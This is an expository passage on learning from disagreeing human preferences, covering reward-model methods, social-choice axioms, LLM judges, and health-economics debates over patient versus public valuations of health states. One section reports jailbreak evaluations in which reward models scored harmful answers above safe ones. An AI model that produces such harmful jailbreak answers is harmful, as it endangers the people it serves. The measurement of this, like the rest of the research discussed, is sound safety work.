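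Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that preference learning recovers the order of average utilities under certain conditions, mainly that people's deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every option. This assumption is reasonable for slips and passing moods, but it fails in the Pell Grant example because income affects the value of that information far more than the value of most other answers.

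Asking each person the same question repeatedly can help measure how strongly they prefer an option, but strong preferences are hard to measure this way. Someone who picks an option 73% of the time has a gap of log(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1. Someone with a gap of −5 picks it only about once in 150 answers, so ten repetitions can't distinguish a loss of 5 from a loss of 10. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) shows that this is a problem for any fixed number of repetitions. It constructs two populations whose answers are statistically indistinguishable, even though they differ in which option has the higher average utility.

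Stronger assumptions give better results. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features. They prove that, under this assumption, one comparison per person is enough to find the option with the highest total welfare. Finding out how unequally that welfare is spread needs either two comparisons per person or one answer that records the strength of the preference.

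I doubt that inconsistency is a good measure of intensity, even when there is plenty of data. People consistently choose $101 over $100, though the difference is trivial, and they may waver over which of two patients should get a kidney because both have strong claims.

### Predicting a spread of scores

Developers can at least detect that raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the model predicts a range of scores for each option. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and calculates the chance that option a beats option b as:

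P(a over b) = Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²) )

Φ converts a number into a probability, much like σ in the Bradley-Terry model. Another version divides the scale into fixed steps and predicts a probability for each. Both can use ordinary comparison data and don't need a record of who gave which answer.

The researchers first tried the method on artificial data. Options ran from 0 to 1, and for those below 0.8, everyone's utility was the option's own number. Above 0.8, half the raters got twice that number and the other half got zero. Average utility therefore rose steadily across the whole range, but ordinary preference learning gave scores that closely followed the Borda count. By my calculation, the Borda count puts the option at 1.0 level with the one at 0.45, even though the option at 1.0 has the highest average utility. Distributional preference learning correctly predicted a wide spread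 for the options above 0.8.

They then used a dataset from Anthropic in which half the comparisons are about which answer is more helpful and the other half about which is less harmful. The models' input didn't show which half a comparison came from. To measure the effect of hidden context, they calculated how much of the variation in utility the model could explain from the text alone. The version with a mean and a standard deviation explained 89% of the variation for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data and 53% for the two combined.

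A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot. The researchers checked how often each reward model scored a harmful answer to a jailbreak above a safe one, and how often it agreed with raters about which of two answers was more helpful. All these models used the combined data:

| Score used | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees on helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reward model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
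| Mean and standard deviation: average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation: 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed steps: average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed steps: 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The new models did worse on jailbreaks than the ordinary model when the researchers used the average of each answer's predicted range as its score. They did better only when the researchers used the 1st percentile instead, which penalises any answer that might be very bad by one of the two standards. So the improvement came from the cautious scoring rule, though that rule requires a model that predicts a range.

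The range is limited as evidence about people because it includes raters' mistakes as well as their real differences. Siththaranjan and colleagues count both as hidden context. The formula also treats the scores of two options as unrelated, so the model could show that some people dislike parties and some dislike concerts, but not whether they are the same people. A developer who always chose the option with the best average might therefore disappoint the same group every time without knowing it.

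### A separate score for each rater

To find out who loses, a developer has to record which rater gave which answer. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, consider a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A system that can't tell people apart will give nearly half of them the wrong answer, while one that knows each user's preference could satisfy everyone. Their method has three steps:

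1. Collect comparisons labelled with an anonymous ID for each rater.
2. Learn a set of features that all raters share, along with a weight for each rater on each feature. A rater's score for an answer is the weighted sum of its features.
3. For a new user, keep the features fixed and learn only the weights, using a few comparisons from that user.

For evenings out, the features might be company and quiet, though nobody has to name them. One person may give company a positive weight and another a negative one.

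Barreto and colleagues tested this with simulated raters, who gave different weights to helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions when judging answers to about 60,000 prompts. Personalising the scores made little difference for two of the three new users when the raters mostly had similar preferences. When many of the raters had opposite preferences, the ordinary reward model did no better than guessing, while the personalised model did about as well as before. Given ten comparisons from each new user, the personalised model predicted the preferences of two of them better than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did from the same comparisons, and predicted the third user's about as well.

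In another test, the simulated users cared about simple things such as the length of an answer or how many alliterations it had. With 30 comparisons from one user, the personalised model's choice among 40 answers beat the ordinary model's choice 66% of the time, excluding ties.

Real users would probably be harder to learn from than the simulated raters, who applied their weights perfectly. If users are as changeable as the people in the kidney studies, they would often reverse one or two of their ten comparisons on another day.

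The method is best suited to people judging their own wellbeing. The system needs Ruth's weights to help her plan her own weekend, but when she judges Daniel's weekend, her weights describe her standards, which may be a poor guide to what is good for him.

Different raters' scores can't simply be added together. Someone who answers very consistently gets large weights and someone who wavers gets small ones, so the most consistent raters would have the most influence on the total.

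### Juries and worst-off groups

A developer who has a model of each rater can choose whose predicted answers to count. Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced this idea in 2022 and called it jury learning. The developer specifies a jury, such as twelve people, half of them women, fills it with modelled raters who fit that description, and combines their predicted answers into a verdict.

Suppose 80% of people with normal hearing and 10% of people with hearing loss would find a loud restaurant more pleasant than a quiet one. If a tenth of the raters have hearing loss, 73% of the answers favor the loud restaurant. On a jury where half the members have hearing loss, only 45% do, so the majority favors the quiet one. The method needs many answers from each rater and details about who they are. It makes the weighting of groups explicit, but doesn't settle whether the developer has any right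 to set the weights. A very small jury would also be unreliable, like the small panels in the PRISM simulations.

Other methods are meant to protect the group that does worst. Barreto and colleagues describe one by Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), which doesn't require the groups to be identified in advance. It assumes that the raters are a mixture of groups with different preferences, and alternates between estimating which group each rater belongs to and fitting a reward model to each group. The developer then trains the AI system to maximise the lowest score it gets from any group's reward model.

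This rule would reject an option where 60 people gain 1 unit each and 40 people lose 5 each. But it would also reject one where 95 people gain 10 units each and the other five lose 1 each, so a small group with a minor objection can veto an option. The number of groups matters too, because a large group may contain a minority whose losses don't show up in its average.

Comparing groups also requires a common scale, but Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so which group scores lowest can be arbitrary. "Worst-off" here refers only to how well an answer suits a group's preferences. Wealthy students annoyed by advice about grants could be worst-off in this sense, even though their lives are going well.

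### Judges that predict the split

Many developers now use language models in place of human raters. These model judges normally pick one answer, so they hide disagreement as completely as a majority vote does. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead trained judges to predict what share of people would prefer each answer.

The more successful method needs only one vote per comparison. The judge outputs a probability p that the second answer is better, and its reward is 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the vote went to that answer and 0 otherwise. The average reward is highest when p equals the share of people who prefer the second answer. If that share is 70%, for example, always outputting 70% gives an average reward of 0.79, while always outputting 100% gives 0.70.

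This method reduced the mean squared error of Gemma-2-9B, a small open model used as the judge, from 0.126 to 0.076. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, the judge also gave the same verdict more often, 89% of the time instead of 73%. Training on 50,000 comparisons with one vote each worked better than an alternative method with 5,000 comparisons and ten votes each, probably because the larger set covered a wider range of prompts.

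An error of 0.076 is still large. Its square root is 0.28, so the predicted share was typically off by about 28 percentage points. The test data had only ten votes per comparison, but the resulting noise accounts for at most 0.025 of the 0.076. Without that noise, the typical error would still be at least about 23 points. A much simpler method, which only rescaled the original model's confidence, had an error of 0.084.

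The votes also came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given a random persona for each vote. The results therefore show that a judge can learn to imitate the spread of another model's answers, which may be quite different from the spread of real people's answers. In the one test with human raters, the judge agreed with the majority of three experts 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. That is a good result for a small model, but the test didn't measure whether the judge can predict when people will disagree.

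### Telling contested cases from clear ones

A system that can't predict exactly how raters will split might still recognise that a case is contested and leave it to a person. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the language models they tested in ETHICS were poor at telling contested scenarios from clear ones. The models' AUROC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random contested scenario as more contested than a random clear one, was between 56% and 69%, where guessing gives 50%.

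*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested a popular reward model on 150 pairs of chatbot answers. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer, and the study compared their average estimate with the model's prediction. The correlation was 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer and 0.57 for those with several. A correlation can be lower simply because most of the splits are close to even, but the average error was also larger for prompts with several correct answers, at 26 percentage points compared with 16. When those prompts came from datasets the model had not trained on, the correlation was only 0.25.

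Padmakumar and colleagues then changed the training to require a bigger lead for the winner when people were likely to agree. To estimate agreement, they had Llama 3 70B answer each comparison ten times. Ten identical answers added 1 to the required lead, a 6–4 split added 0.2 and an even split added nothing. The correlation for prompts with several correct answers rose from 0.57 to 0.63, and from 0.25 to 0.38 on the unfamiliar datasets.

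These are modest gains on a small test, and the annotators were guessing how people's opinions would split. The reward model and Gemma-2-9B are also old, so current systems may do considerably better. Still, on this evidence I wouldn't trust a reward model like this to decide which questions about someone's wellbeing are too contested for it to answer.

### Scores that go against everyone

The Borda result at least guarantees that if everybody prefers one option to another, it gets the higher score. This guarantee can fail once a model has to calculate its scores from an option's features, as practical reward models do. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied models whose score is a weighted sum of features. They applied two standards from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions:

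- Pareto optimality: if every rater prefers one option to another, it should get the higher score.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the scores should produce that ranking.

The Bradley-Terry model fails the majority standard on the three Friday evenings. The ranking A, B, C agrees with the majority on every pair, but the model puts B first.

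An example adapted from theirs shows how Pareto optimality can fail. A big party has a value of 2 for size and 1 for food, a medium party has 1 and 1, and a small supper has 0 and 0. Two-thirds of raters like company and good food equally. The other third want as few people as possible and don't care about food. Every comparison splits two to one, so the loss is lowest when the model's scores for the three events are evenly spaced. Size alone gives evenly spaced scores, so the best fit gives food a weight of zero.

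If we add a near-copy of each option, the weights barely change. The copies of the two parties are slightly smaller. The copy of the supper has slightly fewer guests and better food, and the improvement in the food is twice as large as the drop in guests. Everyone prefers this new supper to the old one, because people who like company gain more from the food than they lose from the smaller group, and the others like having fewer guests. But the model's score falls when there are fewer guests and barely rises when the food improves, so the new supper gets the lower score.

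Ge and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry and many similar methods can fail both standards in this way. They also design a rule that meets both. It counts how many other options each option beats by majority vote, and it only considers rankings that the features allow and that never contradict a unanimous preference. Within those limits, it fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the option with the most wins. The rule doesn't measure intensity either, and the paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show that a chatbot trained this way would be better. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates the two standards less often than a linear Bradley-Terry model on both artificial and real data.

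More flexible scores don't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that Pareto optimality can still fail with polynomials of any fixed degree and with simple neural networks of limited size. They attribute the failure to a limit on the gaps between scores. Disagreement penalises large gaps, and the comparisons that are most common, or whose options differ most, largely determine how the model distributes the gaps it can have. They prove that a weighted sum of features satisfies Pareto optimality if the comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly and the two options always differ by the same amount. Few real datasets meet these conditions, but the result suggests that developers could reduce the problem by choosing comparisons more carefully.

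All these failures come from constructed examples, which don't show how often real reward models contradict a preference that every rater shares. Unanimity is also rare among thousands of raters. Hollender and Kraiczy think the problem matters more when the "voters" are a few principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A model could then give a higher score to an answer that is both less helpful and more harmful.

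### When one person's values conflict

Some disagreement occurs within a single rater. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) describes a person as having several priorities, which may favour different options. It adds up the evidence for each option separately. The person is indifferent if there is little evidence for either option and conflicted if there is a lot for both.

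Suppose Ruth has to say whether Daniel should run. Her respect for his decision counts 0.45 in favour of the run, and her worry about his knee counts 0.40 against it. She also has to choose which of two mugs to give him, and she scores the blue one 0.05 and the green one 0. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference, which is 0.05 in both cases, so it predicts that she is almost equally likely to pick either option each time. It can't represent that she finds the decision about the run agonising.

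To see whether such conflict is common, Flanigan and Si examined interviews from an earlier study in which 20 people talked through three choices about who should get a kidney. They found signs of indecision in 18 of the interviews, and eight interviews had signs of it on at least two of the three choices. These signs included hedging and self-correction, so some people may have been thinking aloud before reaching a firm answer. That explanation fits less well with one participant's remark, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

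Flanigan and Si suggest letting people report that they are indifferent or conflicted. In their simulations, this could considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn someone's priorities. It also gives a developer a reason to treat a conflicted answer differently from a careless one.

Other priorities never show up in single comparisons. Suppose a social worker has two places at a summer camp to give to two children, one of whom is her nephew. She cares almost entirely about treating the children equally and very slightly about her nephew. When she is asked who should get the first place, she can't apply equality, because it depends on who gets the second. Her slight preference for her nephew decides her answer, and the same happens when she is asked about the second place. A model that learned from her answers would give him both places, which is nearly the opposite of what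 she wants. Asking more questions of the same kind would not help, because none of her answers would reflect her concern for equality. Flanigan and Si propose asking people about their priorities directly and interpreting their comparisons in that light.

### From many scores to one action

Suppose all these problems were solved, and a developer knew exactly how good each Friday evening would be for each of 100 people, on a shared scale. For 60 of them, the party is worth 10 and dinner 4. For the other 40, the party is worth −2 and dinner 3. The party has the higher total, 520 against 360, and wins a majority vote. Dinner is better for the people who would be worst off, and it wins the Borda count if an evening alone is also on the list.

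A personalised system can recommend the party to some people and dinner to others if everyone can spend Friday as they like, but if they have to spend it together, somebody has to choose whether to maximise total wellbeing, follow the majority or prioritise the people who would do worst. If a model predicts a range of scores, the developer has to decide whether to use the average or the 1st percentile. With a jury, the developer has to decide how to combine its members' answers into a verdict. Even when a judge correctly predicts a 60–40 split, the developer still needs a rule for what to do about the disagreement.

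## Should the person affected or outside judges set the value?

Public health services that can't afford every treatment face the same question. To compare treatments, they need a number for how good life is with each condition, and people who live with a condition often give a different number from people who only imagine it. Health economists have argued for decades about whose number to use, and the answer affects which treatments health services pay for.

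### Quality-adjusted life years

Health economists usually measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs:

QALYs = years × value of the health state

A year in full health has a value of 1, and being dead has a value of 0. Some people put the worst health states below 0.

Suppose Daniel's knee never heals, and he lives with pain and a limp. A researcher asks him to imagine ten more years like this, then asks how many years in full health would be equally good. If he says eight, he is willing to give up two of the ten years to be rid of the problem, so the value of his health state is 8 / 10 = 0.8.

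This method is called time trade-off. Krabbe (2013), in *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health*, describes it as the dominant method in health economics but lists several problems. One is that the calculation works only if the value of a health state doesn't depend on how long the state lasts. If Daniel would give up four years out of twenty, he would also have to be willing to give up six months out of two and a half years. But a parent of small children might refuse to give up any time out of five years and readily give up some out of forty.

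The main alternatives have problems too:

| Method | What the person does | A common problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard gamble | Accepts a risk of death for a chance of full health | Answers depend on attitudes to risk, and many people find probabilities difficult |
| Visual analogue scale | Marks a point between the worst and best imaginable health | It requires no sacrifice and doesn't show where being dead belongs |
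| Person trade-off | Chooses between policies that help different groups of people | Views about fairness can affect the answer |

Most patients never do any of these tasks. They fill in a short questionnaire, often the EQ-5D, which asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The version with three possible answers to each question distinguishes 3⁵ = 243 health states. Researchers survey people about some of these states and estimate values for the rest. The value assigned to the state a patient reports usually comes from other people's judgements.

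### How the choice changes spending

Suppose the public values a condition at 0.5 and patients value it at 0.8. A health service can pay for a cure that lasts ten years, or for a drug that gives people with the condition ten extra years of life without curing it.

| Treatment | Benefit with the public's value | Benefit with patients' value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cure lasting ten years | 10 × (1 − 0.5) = 5 QALYs | 10 × (1 − 0.8) = 2 QALYs |
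| Ten extra years with the condition | 10 × 0.5 = 5 QALYs | 10 × 0.8 = 8 QALYs |

The treatments are equally good if we use the public's value, but the extra years are four times as good as the cure if we use the patients' value. So using patients' higher values helps people who need treatment to stay alive, but puts people who want a cure at a disadvantage.

Real gaps are often smaller. Van Dongen, van Hooff and colleagues (2019) found that 5,037 people with chronic back pain valued their own health at 0.515 on average, compared with 0.445 using the Dutch public's values for the same health states (*Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences*). Over ten years, a gap of 0.07 comes to 0.7 QALYs per patient. The size of the gap is uncertain because the public's values came from only 205 adults, and the researchers had to use other people's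 ratings of death and full health to convert the patients' answers.

The gap was roughly half as large for patients with another illness, and larger for patients with support from family and friends. Van Dongen and colleagues worry that using patients' values would be unfair if some groups systematically rate the same health lower than others do. But patients with another illness may have rated their health lower because it was worse in a way that the EQ-5D's five questions don't cover.

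The public is sometimes less pessimistic than patients. Powell, Karimi and colleagues (2022) report in *Hypothetical versus experienced health state valuation* that, compared with patients, the public overestimated the effects of problems with mobility and self-care but underestimated those of anxiety and depression. Similarly, in large Swedish and Chinese surveys, anxiety or depression had the largest effect of the five EQ-5D problems on how people valued their own health. Using patients' values could therefore shift money towards treating mental illness.

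### Whose values, and of what?

Brazier, Rowen and colleagues (2017), in *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation*, point out that the debate treats two questions as one: who gives the value, and whether they are valuing their own health or a description of a health state.

| | A described health state | Their own current health |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General public | The usual surveys behind EQ-5D values | The Swedish and Chinese surveys |
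| Patients | Patients who judge states described to them | Patients with a particular condition |

Most comparisons are between the top left and bottom right boxes, so they change both factors at once. The boxes also overlap, since a random sample of the public includes people who are ill. Machine learning datasets fit the same table. In ETHICS, outsiders judged descriptions, while the workers in VCE reported their own emotions.

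Countries differ on whose values to use. In its 2013 guide, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises on health spending in England and Wales, recommended using the values that members of the public give to health states described to them. In its 2017 guidelines, Sweden's Dental and Pharmaceutical Benefits Agency preferred values from people who are in the health state. Powell and colleagues still described the two countries' approaches this way in 2022.

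Some arguments for these rules are about who can better estimate how good life is with a condition. Others are about who is entitled to decide how public money is spent. Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020), in *Whom should we ask?*, reviewed 82 articles and found that writers often answer the first question with arguments that only bear on the second. For example, both sides claim that their choice protects patients. The figures for the cure and the drug show that either side can be right, depending on the treatment, but neither claim is evidence of whether 0.5 or 0.8 is more accurate.

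### What patients know

The main argument for asking patients is that they know what their condition is like. Members of the public have to rely on a short description, which they may understand in different ways. In a focus group run by Powell and colleagues, one person took "moderately anxious" to mean extremely anxious, while another thought it meant not very anxious.

Outsiders also tend to imagine the wrong period. When they think about blindness, they may picture going blind instead of having been blind for years. Suppose the value of life with blindness is 0.4 in the first year and 0.8 in each of the next nine, for an average of 0.76. Someone who pictures only the first year will say 0.4, which is far too low. A patient in the fifth year will say 0.8, which is slightly too high because it leaves out the first year.

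Another mistake is to concentrate on what a condition takes away, which psychologists call a focusing effect. Someone who imagines having Daniel's knee may think of the races he will miss and forget that he still has his friends and his job. Helgesson and colleagues doubt that giving the public more information would correct these mistakes.

Patients' answers also have weaknesses. In a time trade-off, patients know their current health but have to imagine full health, which they may not have had for decades. Brazier and colleagues think this could be as hard as it is for a healthy person to imagine being ill. Patients also have to imagine living in their current health for ten years and then dying.

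Patients and healthy people may each be better at judging differences between states close to their own. Being paralysed on one side may seem about as bad to a healthy person as being paralysed on one side and unable to speak, but keeping the ability to speak makes an enormous difference to somebody who is paralysed. Patients may be less sensitive to small differences near full health.

Surveys also miss many of the people in the worst health. In the Swedish survey of about 46,000 people, only about 50 (0.1%) reported the most severe level of mobility problems. Some people are too ill to take part, and those whose condition has affected them most may not want to. It may also be wrong to ask a dying person to imagine trading years of life for a return to full health. The patients who do answer could therefore be doing better than others in the same state, which would make the average too high.

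The psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed avoiding imagination by measuring how people feel from moment to moment. Researchers can contact people at random times of day, or ask them how they felt during each of the previous day's activities. One possible score is the share of time when a person's strongest negative feeling outweighs their strongest positive one. Economists object that people give up nothing when they make these reports, so it is unclear whether two people's scores mean the same thing. The method also covers only feelings, so it suits hedonists best.

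Changing who gives the values doesn't help if the questionnaire leaves out what matters to patients. For *Defining health-related quality of life for young wheelchair users* (2017), Bray, Noyes and colleagues interviewed 11 young people and 24 parents, who described a good life in terms of health, taking part in things and feeling fulfilled. The researchers concluded that standard questionnaires aren't sensitive enough for this group. Patients may also read the questions differently. Brazier and colleagues quote someone with a spinal cord injury who took "walking" to mean "wheeling". That person could report no problem with walking, and the survey would then put them in the same state as someone who can run upstairs.

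### When adaptation hides harm

Outsiders overlook adaptation, which is also the main reason for doubting patients' own ratings. Suppose Daniel rated his life at 8 out of 10 before his injury, 4 just after it and 8 again two years later. His rating could have recovered in several ways. The list is adapted from work by Menzel and others, which Helgesson and colleagues discuss.

| What changed | What happened to Daniel | Has his life improved since the injury? |
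| --- | --- | --- |
| Skills | He has learned to get around with little pain | Yes |
| Activities | He swims, and enjoys it as much as he enjoyed running | Yes |
| Goals | He has lost interest in racing and wants to coach children | Probably, if coaching is as good for him |
| Expectations | He has stopped hoping for much | He feels better, but may have gained nothing else |
| Beliefs | He won't admit how badly he limps | He feels better, but partly because of a mistake |
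| Use of the scale | He now compares himself with other injured people | Not necessarily |

People who favour patients' values tend to cite the first few rows, and people who favour the public's values tend to cite the last few. The review uses the same quotation to support both sides when it lists one kind of adaptation, in which people learn to want only what they can achieve. The rating of 8 doesn't show which kind of adaptation has taken place.

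These arguments show that patients' ratings can be too high, but not that the public's ratings are more accurate. A healthy person's guess of 4 may describe only the first few weeks after the injury. It would be more useful to ask Daniel what he does all day and what he would do if his knee healed, since his answers could distinguish some of the rows.

The happy slave argument starts with a slave who is content and says that he prefers slavery to freedom. Most people would still say that slavery is bad for him, because he has interests in freedom and opportunity that his contentment doesn't satisfy. By analogy, a disability could take away valuable opportunities even from someone who doesn't miss them.

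Whether patients should set the value of a health state depends on what a health state is. If it is only how it feels to be in that state, patients are the final authority, and most of the supposed errors in their ratings aren't errors. If it also includes what a person is able to do, as the philosopher Norman Daniels and others have argued, patients may overlook a real loss. Helgesson and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

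Even if lost opportunities count, that alone doesn't justify using the public's values. Nobody decides that slavery is bad by asking free people how many years of life they would give up to avoid it. To learn what opportunities a disability takes away, researchers would have to study what disabled people can and can't do, and disabled people are an obvious source of that information. Researchers also risk treating every satisfied disabled person as mistaken, so that nothing these people said could count as evidence that their lives are going well. Anyone who rejects their reports therefore needs a specific reason to think they are missing something. What counts as such a reason depends on when it is right to correct a person's preferences.

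### Vested interests

Patients might exaggerate how bad their condition is so that the health service will pay for treatment. Helgesson and colleagues reply that patients don't seem to be acting out of self-interest, because they usually give their condition a higher value than the public does, which makes a cure look less worthwhile.

This is only a partial answer. If a patient's honest value is 0.9 and they say 0.8 to make treatment look more valuable, their answer is still higher than the public's 0.5. The incentive also depends on the treatment. A patient who wants a drug that prolongs life without curing the condition benefits from a high value, because each extra year then counts for more. But patients often fill in these questionnaires as part of routine care, as those with back pain did before their first appointment, and may not know that anyone uses the answers to set values.

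Some supporters of using the public's values compare the public to people behind a veil of ignorance, who choose rules for society without knowing their own place in it. In 1996, an American expert panel on cost-effectiveness used this idea to support asking the public. But survey respondents aren't behind a veil, because most know they are healthy, and healthy taxpayers have their own interests. One article in the review uses a version of the same thought experiment to argue for patients' values instead.

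### The people who pay

The most popular arguments for using the public's values are that taxpayers fund the health service, or that it belongs to everyone. These may be good reasons for giving the public a say in how to divide the budget. Voters could reasonably decide, for example, to give priority to the people in the worst health even when other treatments would produce more QALYs. But people don't learn what an illness is like by paying for its treatment. In one of Powell's focus groups, a participant compared the usual method of asking the public to asking passers-by what a Porsche is like to drive when its owner is standing there.

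Supporters sometimes call the public's answers "social values". Helgesson and colleagues think this is misleading because respondents are asked to imagine being in a health state themselves, not to judge what would be good for society. The result is therefore an average of individual guesses about a personal experience.

A related argument treats public healthcare as insurance. People choose insurance before they know whether they will fall ill, so their preferences while healthy are the ones that matter. This gives healthy people the right to choose the policy, but if they are sensible, they will also want to know what the illnesses are like. The argument is therefore compatible with asking patients about their illnesses and telling healthy people the answers before they choose.

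Welfare economics also leaves open whether patients or the public should set the value. It usually starts from each person's own valuation of their wellbeing, which seems to favour patients because they gain or lose from the treatment. But any citizen might need the treatment one day, so the public has a stake in it too.

Helgesson and colleagues conclude that patients are probably the most accurate source overall, though they don't consider the case conclusive. One of the four, Kristina Burström, had already published a set of values based on people's own experience, as they acknowledge in the review. The conclusion still seems right for physical conditions that patients can describe and have lived with for some time. It is weaker for severe conditions, where many patients can't answer, and for conditions that affect people's judgement.

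### What the public thinks

If the public is entitled to set the values, it could choose to let patients set them. Powell and colleagues asked 30 people in the UK about this in six focus groups. Participants first imagined living for ten years in two health states, one with moderate physical problems and one with moderate mental ones. The researchers then showed them how patients' answers differed from the public's and discussed with them what to do about the difference.

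Participants were generally surprised that the health service relies on the judgements of people who only imagine being ill. Most saw patients' answers as more accurate, although they mentioned vested interests and suggested that some mental illnesses might distort those answers. Some still wanted the public to have a say. The groups were small, and participants had just seen evidence that people like them tend to misjudge illness, which probably made them less willing to trust the public. The study is better evidence of what people think after learning about the problem than of public opinion in general.

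Participants also suggested compromises, such as giving the public 50% of the weight, patients 25%, and carers and relatives 25%. If these groups valued a condition at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6, the result would be 0.25 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.6. This may be a fair way to share influence, but it gives a good estimate only if the groups' errors happen to cancel out.

Another option is to inform members of the public about patients' experiences before they give their values. Participants liked this idea as long as the information didn't influence people, which is a difficult condition to meet. A film about a man who has returned to work after losing a leg will probably raise the values, and one about his first month in hospital will probably lower them. Both could be accurate, and somebody has to decide how much time to give each.

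Versteegh and Brouwer, whose work several of these papers cite, suggest calculating a treatment's benefits with both sets of values. If the treatment is worth its cost either way, nobody needs to choose between them. If the results differ, as they do for the cure and the drug, decision-makers can at least see that their decision depends on whose values they use.

### Disability weights

The World Health Organization compares health across countries using disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. These count losses instead of gains, so a year lived with a condition weighted 0.2 counts as a fifth of a healthy year lost. Medical experts supplied the early weights. The Global Burden of Disease project later moved from expert panels to members of the public, who compared hypothetical people in different states of health. Most doctors haven't had the diseases they treat, so this replaced one group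 of outside judges with another.

Comparing two people is easier than trading years of life, and the answers suit the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models. Krabbe lists invariance as a requirement of good measurement, meaning that results shouldn't depend on who makes the judgements. Answers from patients and healthy people fail this requirement if the two groups disagree systematically, because the values then depend on how many people from each group took part.

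Agreement between countries wouldn't remove this doubt, because healthy people everywhere could make the same focusing mistake. The wording of the question matters too. Someone in deep grief may be healthier than a contented person who uses a wheelchair, but have much lower wellbeing. A weight based on who is healthier measures the loss of health, and anyone who uses it to measure wellbeing is assuming that wellbeing falls along with health.

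Krabbe proposes a model that uses patients' answers to place their own state and other described states on a single scale. He argues that this would largely prevent the bias from adaptation. It might well help with changes in how patients use a rating scale, because patients compare states instead of rating them from 1 to 10. It is harder to see how comparisons could correct for lowered expectations, since a patient who no longer cares about walking will presumably give it little weight when comparing health states.

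### Why one person's preferences aren't enough

Even if patients are the best judges of their own conditions, health services still have to compare one patient with another. Suppose a clinic can treat either Daniel's knee or Sam's migraines. Daniel would give up two of his next ten years to be cured, and Sam would give up four. On these figures, treating Sam produces 4 QALYs over ten years and treating Daniel produces 2.

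This calculation assumes that a healthy year is worth the same to both of them. Suppose we could measure their wellbeing in a common unit, and got these results:

| | Healthy year | Year with the condition | Loss per year | Value from time trade-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daniel | 10 | 8 | 2 | 8 / 10 = 0.8 |
| Sam | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 / 5 = 0.6 |

The two conditions do equal harm. Sam is willing to give up more years only because he gets less out of each healthy year, and we couldn't learn that from either man's choices about his own life. Counting everyone's healthy years equally may be a fair rule for a health service, but it doesn't show that everyone gets the same amount of wellbeing from them.

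Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, explain why this is a particular problem for preference-based theories of wellbeing. A hedonist can try to compare two people's pleasures, perhaps through similarities in their brains, and an objective list theorist can compare their circumstances. But Daniel's and Sam's preferences form separate rankings, and neither ranking shows how its positions compare with those in the other. We still make such comparisons with confidence. In one of the paper's examples, a donor who gives $5 towards mosquito nets loses far less than a child can expect to gain from protection against malaria.

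The economist John Harsanyi's solution, first proposed in 1953, relies on an outside judge with extended preferences. These are preferences between being one person, with that person's tastes, and being another person, with theirs. For example, Ruth might consider whether she would rather be Daniel with his bad knee or Sam with his migraines. She must use Daniel's tastes when she imagines being Daniel and Sam's when she imagines being Sam.

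Harsanyi used gambles to measure how large the differences are. Suppose Ruth thinks that, of the four lives, being Daniel with a healed knee is the best and being Sam with migraines is the worst. We score these lives 1 and 0. If she is indifferent between being Sam without migraines and a gamble with a 60% chance of the best life and a 40% chance of the worst, Sam's life without migraines scores 0.6. If the same method gives Daniel's life with a bad knee a score of 0.7, treating Daniel adds 0.3 and treating Sam adds 0.6, so the clinic should treat Sam.

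Harsanyi also imagined a spectator with an equal chance of being anyone in society, who would want the highest possible average utility. But choices between gambles reflect attitudes to risk as well as wellbeing. If Ruth were more cautious, she would need a better chance of the best life before she accepted the gamble, so she would give Sam's life without migraines a higher score even if her view of how good that life is had not changed.

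### Empathy and sympathy

In *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons*, Adler agrees that comparisons need spectators but objects to asking them to imagine being someone else, partly because this may be impossible. A woman born in 1980 can't coherently ask what she would want if she were Cleopatra, because someone born in the first century BC would not be her.

A second problem is that the spectator may prefer a life for reasons that have nothing to do with how good it is for the person living it. Adler imagines a society of five people with incomes from $20,000 to $100,000. An entirely impartial spectator wouldn't care which of the five she was, since the society is the same either way. But the richest person is normally better off than the poorest. Similarly, a spectator who thinks criminals deserve punishment might prefer being a criminal in prison to being one who got away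 with it, even though prison is worse for the criminal.

Adler therefore replaces empathy with sympathy, which means caring about a person for that person's sake. The method has two parts:

1. To compare two possible lives for Daniel, the spectator cares only about Daniel and asks which life she would prefer for him.
2. To compare Daniel's life with Sam's, she judges which of them is better off. She can't simply ask what she would prefer, because nobody can care only about Daniel and only about Sam at the same time.

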